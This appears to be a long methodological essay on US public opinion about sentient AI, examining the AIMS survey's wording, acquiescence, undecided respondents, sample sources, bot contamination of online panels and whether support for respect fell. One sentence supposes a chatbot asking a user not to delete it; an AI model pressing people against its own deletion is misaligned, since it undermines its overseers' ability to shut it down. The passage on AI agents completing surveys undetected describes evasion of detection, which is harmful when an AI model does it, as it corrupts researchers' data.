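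To test this, he used a statistical model with two parts. One part predicts whether a person gives an opinion, and the other predicts what that opinion is, based on characteristics such as age, income and political beliefs. He could then check whether people who were more willing to answer than the model predicted were also more supportive than it predicted. If so, people who give no opinion are probably less supportive than their characteristics suggest.

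Berinsky found a strong correlation of this kind (0.75, where 1 is perfect). Correcting for it reduced estimated support for federal action from 49.4 to 35.9 percent.

Nobody can check that estimate directly, so Berinsky tried the same method on an election. Polls in the last days before New York's 1989 mayoral election gave David Dinkins, who was black, a lead of 14 to 18 points over Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. Dinkins won by less than 3. In the poll Berinsky analysed, 14 percent of registered voters were undecided. His model estimated Dinkins's share of the two-candidate vote at 55.3 percent before the correction and 51.8 percent after it. The actual share was 51.2 percent.

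The match is impressive, but it comes from only one election, and the method depends on assumptions about influences that nobody measured. Some undecided voters may also have been truly undecided until election day.

According to the book review *Silent Voices* (2005), Berinsky later called the general problem "exclusion bias". Polls leave out the preferences of people who say they don't know, and those people may differ from everyone else. *Silent Voices or More than a Feeling?* (Martinez and Ramírez, 2025) treats as established that people say "don't know" or skip questions to avoid expressing unpopular views, and applies the idea to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

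Probably few AIMS respondents were hiding their views. They answered online, without an interviewer to impress, and it isn't clear which view of sentient AI would be embarrassing. One person might not want to admit that they don't care whether a machine suffers, while another might feel silly for caring.

Pauketat and colleagues asked respondents whether the people who matter to them think that AI can't have feelings. Those who said yes showed more moral concern for AI, though they should have shown less if they were simply following the people around them. Pauketat and colleagues couldn't explain this result, and they warn that a single question is a weak measure of social norms.

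Even in the worst case, concealment wouldn't overturn the result on respect, since a majority of all respondents openly agreed.

A less dramatic problem is that some groups decline to answer more often than others. *The willingness to state an opinion* reports that people with lower incomes are more likely to say "don't know" to political questions. It argues that a lack of time or education is only part of the reason, and that poorer people may also feel less entitled to have political opinions. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, the least informed people were about twice as likely to choose "don't know" as the best informed.

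Removing undecided respondents partly undoes the weighting, because it changes the mix of incomes in the sample again. Suppose that 24 percent of the poorer half of the population have no opinion on treating sentient AI with respect, compared with 10 percent of the richer half. The poorer half then makes up only 46 percent of people with an opinion. If agreement differed by 10 points between the two halves, overall agreement would be off by less than half a point, so the effect of income alone is probably small. Differences that the census doesn't measure, such as whether people have ever thought about AI, could matter more.

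### How easily opinions about AI move

Opinions about AI's moral standing seem easy to change. Lima and colleagues found in 2020 that short texts correcting misconceptions increased support for AI rights. Allen and Caviola found in 2024 that a persuasive chatbot could increase people's moral concern for AI.

These results don't prove that participants had no real opinions at the start. Someone who learns something relevant has a good reason to change their mind, unlike someone with a nonattitude, whose answers change for no reason. The participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped for, or gone back to their old views a week later. Still, if a few paragraphs can shift the percentages, a survey result on AI rights will depend on what people read or watched shortly before.

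Similar results across AIMS waves are only weak evidence that individual opinions are stable. Each wave had a new sample, and the percentages would be much the same every time even if everyone answered by flipping a coin. To measure stability, researchers would need to ask the same people twice, a few weeks apart, without telling them anything in between.

Researchers who asked people the same question twice would need to compare the share who gave the same answer with the share expected by chance. If everyone answered at random, with a 75 percent chance of agreeing each time, 62.5 percent would still take the same side twice (0.75² + 0.25²). So if 65 percent kept their answer about respect, that would be almost no evidence of real opinions, while 90 percent would be strong evidence.

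A cheaper improvement would be to ask people who choose "no opinion" why they chose it. One follow-up question could separate those who find the issue difficult from those who think it is nonsense.

### Are first reactions worth measuring?

Even unsettled opinions are probably worth measuring. Most people will not have studied the question before they first have to react to it, perhaps when a chatbot asks them not to delete it or a politician proposes a law. A survey of people who have not studied it either may predict that reaction quite well.

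Even if people made up their answers on the spot, they were clearly responding to what the AIMS statements said. In 2023, agreement ranged from 35.6 percent for joining a demonstration to about 76 percent for the statement against torture. If people had answered at random, every statement would have gotten about 50 percent agreement.

First reactions may have little political effect, which weakens this argument. Converse thought that only an issue public really matters in politics, because its members are the ones who write letters and change their votes over an issue. On AI welfare, that group could be tiny, and it might not lean the same way as the 71 percent who agreed in 2023 that sentient AI should be treated with respect.

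First reactions may also be a poor guide to opinion after a public debate. In Converse's data, people's loyalty to a political party was far more stable than their views on any policy. He also noted that even the least informed voters quickly learned in 1960 that John F. Kennedy was Catholic, a simple fact that influenced many of their votes. If one US party supported AI welfare and the other opposed it, voters could learn that just as quickly. Many might then adopt their party's position, including some who had agreed with the statement about respect and some who had chosen "no opinion".

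## How question wording and answer choices change support

All six AIMS statements about how people should treat sentient AI are worded so that agreeing is the kind answer. Respondents say how far they agree, for example, that sentient AI deserves respect, that it belongs in the moral circle and that torturing it is wrong. A person who agrees with whatever they read would therefore appear to support treating AI well.

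### Agreeing out of habit

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Disagreeing can feel rude, and thinking of reasons to disagree takes effort. Some people may also assume that whoever wrote the statement knows more than they do.

Researchers can measure acquiescence by giving one group a statement and another group its opposite. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this in the 1970s, about 60 percent of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 57 percent of the other group agreed with the reverse. If everyone answered consistently, the two figures would add up to no more than 100 percent. They add up to 117, which suggests that about 17 percent of people would have agreed with either statement.

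AIMS has no reversed version of its statement about treating sentient AI with respect. Anthis and colleagues say they included some reversed questions but did not vary the wording systematically because they worried about the survey's length. In an earlier survey about animal farming, the Sentience Institute also left most statements unreversed, to avoid confusing people, and admitted that this might have been the wrong decision. The worry about confusion was reasonable, because supporters of a ban would have to disagree with "I do not support a ban on factory farming", and some would be confused by the double negative.

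Two statements in the 2023 supplement are nearly opposites. Among people with an opinion, 47.9 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. If the same people had opinions on both, at least 5 percent agreed with both. A person could consistently hold both views, since a government could fully control an AI and use it to start a war that kills everyone. The overlap could be much bigger than 5 percent, because some people may have disagreed with both statements. The totals are therefore only weak evidence of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

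Answers about the pace of AI development are a stronger hint that question wording affects support. In the supplement, 48.9 percent of respondents chose "too fast" over "fine", "too slow" and "not sure". But 71.0 percent of those with an opinion agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Even if 12 percent had no opinion, that is 62 percent of all respondents, so at least 13 percent supported slowing AI development although they had not called it too fast. Some of them may have been unsure about the pace and wanted to be careful. Others probably agreed because the statement sounded sensible.

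Still, acquiescence doesn't seem to overwhelm people's views. Respondents to the supplement also saw the statement "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", and Anthis and colleagues report that substantial majorities favoured slowing down even after accounting for acquiescence. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 66 percent of the public agreed that governments should regulate AI with subjective experience immediately, and 70 percent rejected the idea that governments should never regulate it, though people who agreed with everything would have accepted both.

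### Could acquiescence explain the majority for respect?

Suppose that a share *a* of opinion-holders agree automatically with any statement and the rest answer sincerely. If a share *p* agree in total, agreement among the sincere respondents is

(*p* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With 17 percent agreeing automatically, as in the crime experiment, 65 percent of the sincere respondents in 2023 would have agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, instead of the published 71.1 percent. The majority among sincere respondents disappears only when *a* reaches 2*p* − 1, which gives these limits:

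| Statement, 2023 | Agreed, of opinion-holders | Automatic agreement needed to remove the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing sentient AI is wrong | 76.4% | 53% |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 71.1% | 42% |
| There should be a global ban on developing AI sentience | 61.5% | 23% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AI | 57.5% | 15% |
| AI deserves respect (without "sentient") | 55.7% | 11% |

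Only 35.6 percent said they would consider joining a demonstration for sentient AI, so at most that share can have been agreeing with everything, which is less than the 42 percent needed to remove the majority for treating sentient AI with respect. The three majorities below it in the table are less secure, and the last two would disappear if acquiescence were as high as in the crime experiment.

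The calculation is a simplification, because few people agree with everything. Someone might agree with a pleasant statement about respect without much thought, but consider the next one more carefully because it mentions a demonstration. If so, acquiescence could inflate agreement about respect by more than the limit of 35.6 percent.

Acquiescence also affects averages. To measure perceived risk in the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues combined the statements on extinction and control with one on the importance of AI safety, and reversed the scores for control. A person who strongly agrees with everything therefore scores high on extinction and low on control, so the effect of acquiescence partly cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in the index of how people think sentient AI should be treated, because agreement raises the score on all six of its statements.

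### Looking decent

Social desirability is the tendency to give the answer that makes a person look good. AIMS respondents answered online, which should reduce it, but people also like to think well of themselves, and saying that a being capable of suffering does not deserve respect feels harsh even in private.

In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that the results might reflect acquiescence in a survey entirely about sentient AI, socially desirable answers to obviously moral questions, or the choice of words such as "sentient", "torture", "blackmail" and "respect". They are still confident in the results as a whole because respondents also endorsed less flattering statements. Most saw AI as a threat and thought it should be subservient to humans.

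The reply partly addresses social desirability, since people who only wanted to seem kind to machines would be unlikely to ask for them to be subservient. But many people see nothing shameful in wanting machines to obey, so they have little reason to hide that view. The reply doesn't address acquiescence at all, because the statements on threat and subservience also used the agree-disagree scale, and a person who agrees automatically would endorse them along with the statement on respect. The low figures for legal rights and the moral circle are better evidence that respondents were paying attention.

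### Words that settle the question

The most popular protection for sentient AI that Anthis and colleagues tested in 2023 was protection from people who "derive pleasure from inflicting physical or mental pain on them". About 77 percent of respondents who gave an opinion agreed. Disagreeing would mean siding with sadists. Someone could agree purely out of disgust at such people, or out of fear that anyone who enjoys hurting a robot will go on to hurt humans.

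The AIMS statement about blackmail is an even less direct measure of concern for AI. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that it is wrong to blackmail people by threatening to harm robots or AIs they care about. The victim of the blackmail is a human, so a respondent can agree without caring about the AI.

Two statements about research show how much support can differ within one subject. In 2023, 65.2 percent of respondents supported "safeguards on scientific research practices" that protect the well-being of sentient AI, but only 49.2 percent supported a global ban on using sentient AI in medical experiments without its consent. The same sample answered both on the same scale. A ban is stricter than safeguards, so some of the 16-point difference must reflect views on the policies themselves. But few people dislike the word "safeguards," and respondents did not have to say how strict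 the safeguards should be.

"Deserve" and "respect" are milder than "torture", but they too make disagreement uncomfortable. Disagreeing with the AIMS statement only means saying that nobody owes sentient AI respect, but it can feel like saying that sentient AI deserves contempt. A less emotive statement, such as "People should take the feelings of sentient AIs into account", might get a different result, although "feelings" has its own associations. No wording is completely neutral, so it is worth trying several.

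### Hearing an argument first

The 2023 supplement included a small test of framing, using two questions about whether respondents would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One, copied from a YouGov poll, opened by mentioning that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause on developing certain large AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The other opened by mentioning critics of the letter, who argued that AI research could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

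Support was 69.1 percent after the argument for a pause and 65.9 percent after the argument against it, which suggests that most supporters weren't just following the argument they had read last. However, everyone in the sample seems to have answered both questions, and people who had just supported a pause may have wanted to stay consistent. Showing each person only one version would avoid this problem. The test also can't measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, because both versions ended with the same choice between support and opposition.

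A six-month pause on "some kinds" of development is also easy to accept. Blaze News' *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 48 percent of US adults said AI development should pause to reduce risks, 31 percent said it should continue and 22 percent didn't know. As reported, this pause had no time limit and wasn't restricted to certain systems. That may be one reason support was about 20 points lower than in 2023, though opinion could also have changed in three years.

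### Agreeing with rights or choosing between rights and control

In AIMS, 37.7 percent of respondents who gave an opinion in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters run for the news service The Center Square, 11 percent chose eventual legal rights or personhood for advanced AI, while 77 percent chose to keep AI a tool under human control.

The polling firm Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for this poll between June 1 and June 4. The Lion reports that 11 percent of both Democrats and Republicans chose rights. Support was higher among people aged 18 to 29 (21 percent) and Black respondents (24 percent), but still far below the AIMS figure.

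News reports mostly paraphrase the answer options, and the paraphrases differ in meaning. In The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* (2026), the first option contrasts a tool controlled by humans with "an entity entitled to legal rights". The Lion describes the second option as "legal rights or personhood" in one place and "legal rights and personhood" in another. Someone who wants a law against cruelty to AI could accept the "or" version but not the "and" version.

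Whatever the exact wording, several differences between the surveys could have contributed to the gap:

- **The undecided.** Leaving out the 12 percent who were not sure raises support in the Center Square poll only to 12.5 percent, so the base explains very little.
- **Sentience.** The poll was about advanced AI, which need not feel anything. AIMS support for legal rights was 26.8 percent without the word "sentient", so this could account for around 11 of the 25 points that remain.
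- **The choice.** AIMS respondents could support legal rights without giving anything up. Voters in the Center Square poll had to turn down human control to do so.
- **Personhood.** The word suggests that AI would count as a kind of human. Mike Noble, the polling firm's founder, himself described the result as a refusal to let AI "basically be considered humans".
- **The people and the year.** Registered voters differ from adults in general, and three years passed between the surveys.

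Having to choose probably affected the results, because the two options are not really opposites. A horse is its owner's property and works under human control, but the law still forbids the owner to starve it. A voter who wants the same arrangement for AI has no good option in the poll and would probably choose "tool". In AIMS, the same voter could agree both that AI should be subservient and that it should have legal rights.

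Verasight's 2025 poll of people who had used AI for emotional support included a middle option, limited rights, which was far more popular than rights similar to those of humans. These respondents were unusual, but the result suggests that a poll offering only the two extremes can hide how many people want something in between.

Having to choose between two statements doesn't always lower support for the more cautious or generous position. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which people read an argument for speeding up AI and an argument against it. Of them, 82 percent chose "We should go slowly and deliberately", and 8 percent chose to speed up. By comparison, 71 percent in the supplement agreed with slowing AI down through regulation. The result of a forced choice depends on how attractive both statements are, and "slowly and deliberately" sounds wise, just as "a tool controlled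 by humans" sounds safe.

The Center Square poll is therefore good evidence that few voters want AI to have a status like a person's, at least when the alternative is human control, but it does little to show that 77 percent would oppose every legal protection for an AI that could suffer.

### Why support for a ban ranges from 31 to 66 percent

The AIMS statement on banning sentient AI reads, "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Pauketat and colleagues drew partly on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in 2021 called for a worldwide moratorium because artificial minds might suffer. Respondents who agreed may have wanted to prevent that suffering, or they may have been afraid of sentient AI.

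Public support varied with what a ban covered. In the 2023 supplement, majorities supported all five proposed bans on technologies such as sentient AI and robot-human hybrids. But in that year's main survey, 47.9 percent supported a ban on using sentient AI for labour without its consent. This ban was less popular than a ban on creating sentient AI, as it had been in 2021.

In 2024, two surveys found very different levels of support for a ban on creating such AI. Pauketat and colleagues report 66 percent in their main sample and 57 percent in a separate sample from Prolific. Dreksler and colleagues, who also recruited from Prolific, found that 31 percent of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience and 41 percent disagreed. The numbers can be lined up like this:

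| Survey | Ban on… | Share of… | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, main sample | AI sentience, worldwide | People with an opinion | 66% |
| AIMS, Prolific sample | AI sentience, worldwide | People with an opinion | 57% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | AI with subjective experience, by governments | People who took a side | 43% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | AI with subjective experience, by governments | Everyone | 31% |

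The first drop, of 9 points, is the easiest to interpret. Both AIMS samples responded to the same statement in the same two months, so the difference comes from who answered.

The next step, of 14 points, combines several changes. A ban on subjective experience would cover more systems than a ban on sentience, including any that could see but not suffer. People who want a ban mainly to prevent suffering may care less about those systems. The word "global" might make a ban seem less realistic, or fairer because no country could gain an advantage by ignoring it.

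Support seems to depend heavily on who is supposed to act. Dreksler and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. The public agreed by 41 to 31 percent, almost exactly the reverse of the result for a government ban. Among those who took a side, support was 57 percent, the same as for the AIMS ban on Prolific. Many people apparently think that companies shouldn't build such AI but don't want governments to forbid it. The AIMS statement doesn't specify who would impose the ban, although a global ban would presumably require governments.

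Chance could also account for a few points. Each respondent saw seven randomly chosen statements out of fourteen about developers, governments and risks, so only about 400 members of the public would have seen the one on a government ban. Around 290 of them took a side, so the 43 percent has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

The last step, of 12 points, comes from including the 28 percent who chose the neutral midpoint or "I don't know". Leaving these people out doesn't show how they would have answered without a midpoint. In AIMS, someone who leans slightly towards a ban has to choose "somewhat agree" or "no opinion", but on a scale with a midpoint, the same person could choose that instead. If the 28 percent had split evenly, support for a ban would have been 45 percent, and if they had all leaned towards one, it would have been 59 percent, still short of 66.

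How much of the gap comes from the sample, the question and the base depends on the order in which they are changed. In one order, the sample accounts for 9 points, the question for 14 and the base for 12. But suppose that 13 percent of each AIMS sample had no opinion, as in the main sample in 2023. Including those people in the base first would lower the main figure from 66 to 57 percent, and then switching to Prolific would lower it to 50. The question would account for the remaining 19 points.

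The steps also affect each other. Question wording influences how many people choose the midpoint, and a midpoint probably attracts some kinds of people more than others. Prolific users might also react differently to the word "government" than the rest of the population. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people from each sample across every combination of wording and scale. But Dreksler and colleagues found no majority for a government ban under either base, so the 66 percent is a poor guide to how many people would support a particular law.

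### The public that wanted to ban slaughterhouses

In the Sentience Institute's 2017 survey on animal farming, 47 percent of US adults with an opinion agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Counting those without an opinion, about 43 percent agreed. Only around 1 percent of Americans appeared to be vegetarian, and in the same survey 97 percent agreed that eating meat is a personal choice.

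Two other researchers, Norwood and Murray, thought the result seemed outrageous, so they repeated the survey in 2018 and got almost the same answer. They then asked the people who supported banning slaughterhouses whether they had known that livestock are killed there and that a ban would leave them unable to eat meat. About 27 percent said no. The true share was probably higher, since it is embarrassing to admit to having supported something without understanding it.

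Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes a more thorough retest from 2022. The organisation told respondents that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, and explained what slaughterhouses are. Respondents then read that supporters of the ban think it is wrong to kill animals, while opponents think people have a right to eat meat and that humane slaughter is possible. They could answer "support", "oppose" or "don't know", and some also had to explain their answer.

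| Question | Respondents | Support, of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Short statement, 2017 | 1,094 | About 43% |
| Proposal with arguments | 350 | 20.4% |
| Proposal with arguments, explanation required | 350 | 7.9% |
| The same, in a larger survey | 2,698 | 15.7% |

In the larger survey, 67.7 percent opposed the ban. Excluding undecided respondents would raise support to only 19 percent, so the way "don't know" answers are counted explains little of the drop.

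The effect of asking for an explanation is less clear. The 95 percent confidence intervals in the smaller experiment were wide, from 11.0 to 34.7 percent without the request and from 4.3 to 14.0 percent with it. Before weighting, the two groups were only 5 points apart. The larger survey also found about twice as much support as the smaller one for the same proposal. Rethink Priorities suggests that the larger survey's many other questions about animals may have led people to answer more sympathetically.

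The retest changed the definition, the arguments, the answer options and the source of the sample together, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The arguments also weren't perfectly balanced. Opponents got three sentences and supporters got two, and one of the opponents' sentences said a ban isn't needed to prevent inhumane killing, which let people reject the ban while still opposing such killing. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that other arguments might produce different results. The retest doesn't show that 16 percent is the true level of support or that 43 percent was a mistake. But people would hear arguments from both sides in a real campaign for a ban, so 16 percent is probably a better guide to how one would go.

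In November 2022, 48 percent of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses inside the city limits. The vote is only limited evidence of opposition to slaughterhouses in general. The group behind the proposal said it had no objection to slaughterhouses elsewhere, so people could have voted for the ban just to avoid living near one.

Rethink Priorities distinguishes direct replications, which repeat a study's procedure, from conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure. Norwood and Murray's first result was a direct replication, and it confirmed that people agree with the short statement, but not that they want to close slaughterhouses. The later AIMS waves are also direct replications. They have consistently found that around seven in ten people with an opinion agree with the statement about respect, but they can't show whether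 its wording inflates agreement because they all use the same wording.

This lesson applies to some statements about AI more than others. Support for closing slaughterhouses fell once people had considered how it would affect what they eat. Agreeing that sentient AI should be treated with respect has no comparable hidden consequence, because the statement doesn't commit anyone to a policy. AIMS also defines sentience, so fewer people should have misunderstood what they were agreeing to. A balanced version might remind respondents that some people think humans should be free to treat machines however they like. That would probably lower agreement, but there is no reason to expect as large a drop as for the slaughterhouse ban.

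The ban on sentient AI is a closer parallel because it is a policy with a large consequence that is missing from the statement. Nobody has an agreed test for sentience, so a government that wanted to be sure of preventing it might have to stop work on many useful systems that feel nothing. Supporters could answer that it is worth losing those systems to avoid creating beings that suffer. In a retest, researchers could present both arguments and then ask whether people would still support the ban if it meant giving up the next generation of chatbots.

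## Who was asked, and whether opinion has changed

The same questions can get different answers from different samples. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to two groups of US adults. They recruited 1,099 through Ipsos and its partner panels, the usual source of AIMS respondents, and 1,510 through Prolific, using its "Representative Sample" option. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the items.

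| | Ipsos and partners | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI is already sentient | 17% | 11% |
| No existing AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure whether any existing AI is sentient | 38% | 25% |
| AI could be sentient | 35% | 41% |
| Has had a conversation with an AI | 29% | 64% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
| Average on how people should treat sentient AI (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
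| Average on the threat from AI (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

People on Prolific were more familiar with AI and more certain that no existing AI is sentient. But the same share of each sample, 25 percent, said that AI could never be sentient.

The 82 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because with samples this large, a gap of 4 or 5 percentage points is enough for statistical significance. The averages for how people should treat sentient AI differ by only about 0.2 points. Still, support for a ban on sentient AI was 9 percentage points lower on Prolific. If agreement with the respect statement differed in proportion to the gap in its index, it would be about 6 percentage points lower there. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also recruited its public sample from Prolific, and among people who took a side, its result on respect was 11 percentage points below the AIMS figure. By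 this rough estimate, the choice of sample could account for about half of that gap.

Prolific's sampling option sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, but not for education or income. Only 0.7 percent of the Prolific sample had not finished high school, compared with 10.4 percent of the Ipsos sample, and 51 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39 percent of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample was also less religious and more liberal. Pauketat and colleagues weighted it only by age, sex and ethnicity, so the weights did not correct the difference in education.

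This group was well educated, yet only 6 percent reported an income of $100,000 or more, compared with 47 percent of the Ipsos sample. The two companies may have measured income differently, for instance if one asked about personal income and the other about household income.

### Why demographics don't explain the gap

An obvious explanation is that Prolific attracts a different mix of people. To test this, Pauketat and colleagues used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study pay gaps. It splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part that differences in their measured characteristics explain and a part they don't.

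Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra point on a scale of exposure to AI goes with 0.2 points more concern for sentient AI, and that people on Prolific average 0.4 points more exposure. The difference in exposure should then make the Prolific sample's average concern 0.08 points higher (0.2 × 0.4). Analysts repeat this for age, income and every other characteristic, add up the results, and compare the total with the actual gap in concern.

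On the treatment of sentient AI, the Ipsos sample scored 0.19 points higher than the Prolific sample. The measured characteristics explained −120 percent of this gap, meaning that, based on those characteristics alone, the Prolific sample should have scored about 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos sample. The unexplained difference is therefore about 0.42 points. On moral concern for particular kinds of AI, the characteristics did help explain the gap, but only 4.3 percent of it.

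A researcher therefore can't fix a Prolific sample by weighting it to match the country's demographics. On the treatment of sentient AI, weighting might even move the result further from the Ipsos figure. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from characteristics they didn't measure, or from complicated interactions between those they did.

One possible explanation is that people in the Ipsos sample were more inclined to agree with statements or give high ratings. That would produce higher scores on all six indices in the comparison, as was found. The indices cover concern for AI, support for campaigning on its behalf, how far people see it as having a mind, caution about creating sentience and fear of AI. A difference in the number of undecided people would not produce this pattern, because counting "no opinion" as 4 pulls every average towards 4, and the Ipsos averages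 were closer to 4 than Prolific's on treatment but further from it on threat.

### Neither sample is a random one

Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos sample as the benchmark because it matches the census on more characteristics, but it is also an opt-in sample. If Ipsos panelists are more likely to agree with statements regardless of their content, the Prolific figures could be more accurate on some questions.

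A staff researcher at Prolific has discussed the comparison publicly. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pauketat recommended that discussion to readers interested in the unknown biases of different online samples, and declined to say which source was better. She estimated that Ipsos costs about 40 to 50 percent more and takes perhaps twice as long.

The Sentience Institute still uses Prolific. In a case study for potential customers, Prolific quotes the institute as trusting it for high-quality data in experiments on AI autonomy and sentience. An experiment compares randomly assigned groups from the same pool, so a pool that is somewhat cool towards AI affects both groups. But such a pool would skew a survey that reports what percentage of Americans hold a view.

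Researchers could find out which sample is closer to public opinion by putting a few AIMS statements to people drawn at random from a list of addresses. This would be expensive and many people would refuse, but the sample would not be limited to people who take surveys as a hobby or for money.

### Careless people and chatbots

Some respondents in online panels click through without reading. Both 2024 samples show hints of unreliable answers: 15 percent of the Ipsos sample and 32 percent of the Prolific sample said they had read a book about the ethics or moral status of AI. A third of any ordinary group is unlikely to have done so. Some people may have counted an article or a science fiction novel.

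However, careless answering can't explain the gap in beliefs about sentience. Suppose the Prolific answers were the true ones, and some people in the Ipsos sample picked "yes", "no" or "not sure" at random. To raise "yes" from 11 to 17 percent, 27 percent of the sample would have to answer at random. "No" would then be about 56 percent and "not sure" 27 percent, but the actual Ipsos figures were 45 and 38 percent.

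A newer worry is that some respondents are not people. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla, Werner and colleagues point out that much of the appeal of recruitment platforms is their promise of "100% human" answers. Also in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI system could complete online surveys without being detected.

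So far, chatbots don't seem to answer surveys often. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human. They flagged about 16 percent of 400 responses from a 13th company, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots that the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged answers therefore probably came from older scripts that fill in forms rather than from chatbots.

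Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who declined to take part, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't check the tool. His objection is serious because a detector that misses a new kind of AI agent will count it as human, and the low count of AI responses will be falsely reassuring.

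Other evidence is mixed. The preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested seven platforms and found wide variation. In a letter that PNAS rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Some human respondents also use chatbots to help them answer surveys. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds of the Prolific users in one survey said they had never used AI to answer open-ended questions, and about a quarter said they sometimes did. This should affect AIMS less, because respondents answer most of its questions by choosing an option.

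The risk to the AIMS results so far is small. The 2021 wave took place before ChatGPT existed, and few AI systems could have completed a survey unaided in 2023. Even heavy contamination would not have overturned the majority for respect. If 16 percent of the 2023 respondents who gave an opinion had been scripts clicking at random, about 75 percent of the real people would have agreed. If the scripts had all agreed, the figure for real people would be 66 percent. But AI agents are far more capable now, and Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't confidently predict even a couple of months ahead.

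Mechanical Turk's record is a bigger problem for older research on AI rights. Mechanical Turk supplied 1,270 of the 1,434 participants in the 2020 study by Lima and colleagues. According to Anthis and colleagues, participants tended to oppose most of the 11 rights in the study, except protection from cruel treatment. This matches the results in AIMS, which is some reassurance that the pattern didn't come from careless answers.

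### Outside the United States

Anthis and colleagues describe AIMS as the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI, and it covers only the United States. The closest European evidence is a small survey by Loakman and Lin. They didn't ask people to assume that AI was sentient, so their results can't show whether Europeans are less sympathetic than Americans to an AI that can suffer.

Comparable figures for Asia, Africa and Latin America seem to be missing, and there is reason to expect they would differ. In the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues drew on research about beliefs in Japan to ask people whether artificial beings contain a spirit. People who believed this showed more moral consideration for AI, and the belief predicted moral consideration more consistently than a general tendency to see human qualities in things did. In a country where more people hold such beliefs,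 support for respecting AI might be higher and might depend less on whether the AI can suffer. According to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026), the Sentience Institute is studying how people in Japan interact with robots.

Translation would make it harder to compare countries. A word for "respect" that suggests deference to elders is likely to get less agreement than one that suggests ordinary politeness. Researchers would need to test several translations before attributing a difference between countries to moral views.

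### Did support for respect fall?

Among US opinion-holders, agreement that sentient AI deserves respect went from 74.91 percent in 2021 to 71.1 percent in 2023. To see whether chance could explain a fall of 3.8 points, we can divide it by its standard error, a measure of how much two samples typically differ by luck:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 ÷ *n*₁ + 1 ÷ *n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the effective sample sizes of 942 and 1,109, and *p* is the share in both samples combined, 72.9 percent. The standard error is 1.97 points, so *z* is 3.81 ÷ 1.97, or 1.93. The fall is just short of statistical significance, for which the usual threshold is 1.96.

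This calculation overstates the evidence for a change, because the percentages leave out people with no opinion. If they made up 17 percent of both samples, the effective sample sizes are about 782 and 920, and *z* drops to 1.76. If opinion had not changed, two samples would differ by at least this much about 8 percent of the time.

Pauketat and colleagues also made 93 comparisons between the waves. If nothing had changed, four or five of these would still look significant by chance at a 5 percent threshold. The researchers corrected for this, which made it even harder for a change to count as significant.

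Opinion may still have changed. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 points to a tiny rise, and the best estimate is a fall of about 4 points. AIMS is not very sensitive to modest changes, and a survey of its size would miss a real drop of 6 points about one time in five.

Agreement that sentient AI belongs in the moral circle fell by a similar amount, but this is not independent confirmation because the same people answered both questions. A sample that happened to include more sceptics would lower both figures.

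### The abstract that seemed to report a rise

Support for treating sentient AI with respect had fallen by 2023, and support for legal rights had barely moved, from 37.2 to 37.7 percent. Someone who read only the 2024 abstract by Anthis and colleagues would probably think that support for respect had increased. The abstract reports that moral concern for AI well-being was higher than predicted in 2021 and "significantly increased in 2023", then gives as examples the 71 percent who agreed about respect and the 38 percent who supported legal rights.

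Anthis and colleagues may have meant the examples to show only that concern was higher than predicted. The increase was in answers to different questions, which ask how much moral concern people should show for particular kinds of AI. In their report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues list a significant rise in concern for animal-like companion robots and a non-significant rise for language algorithms.

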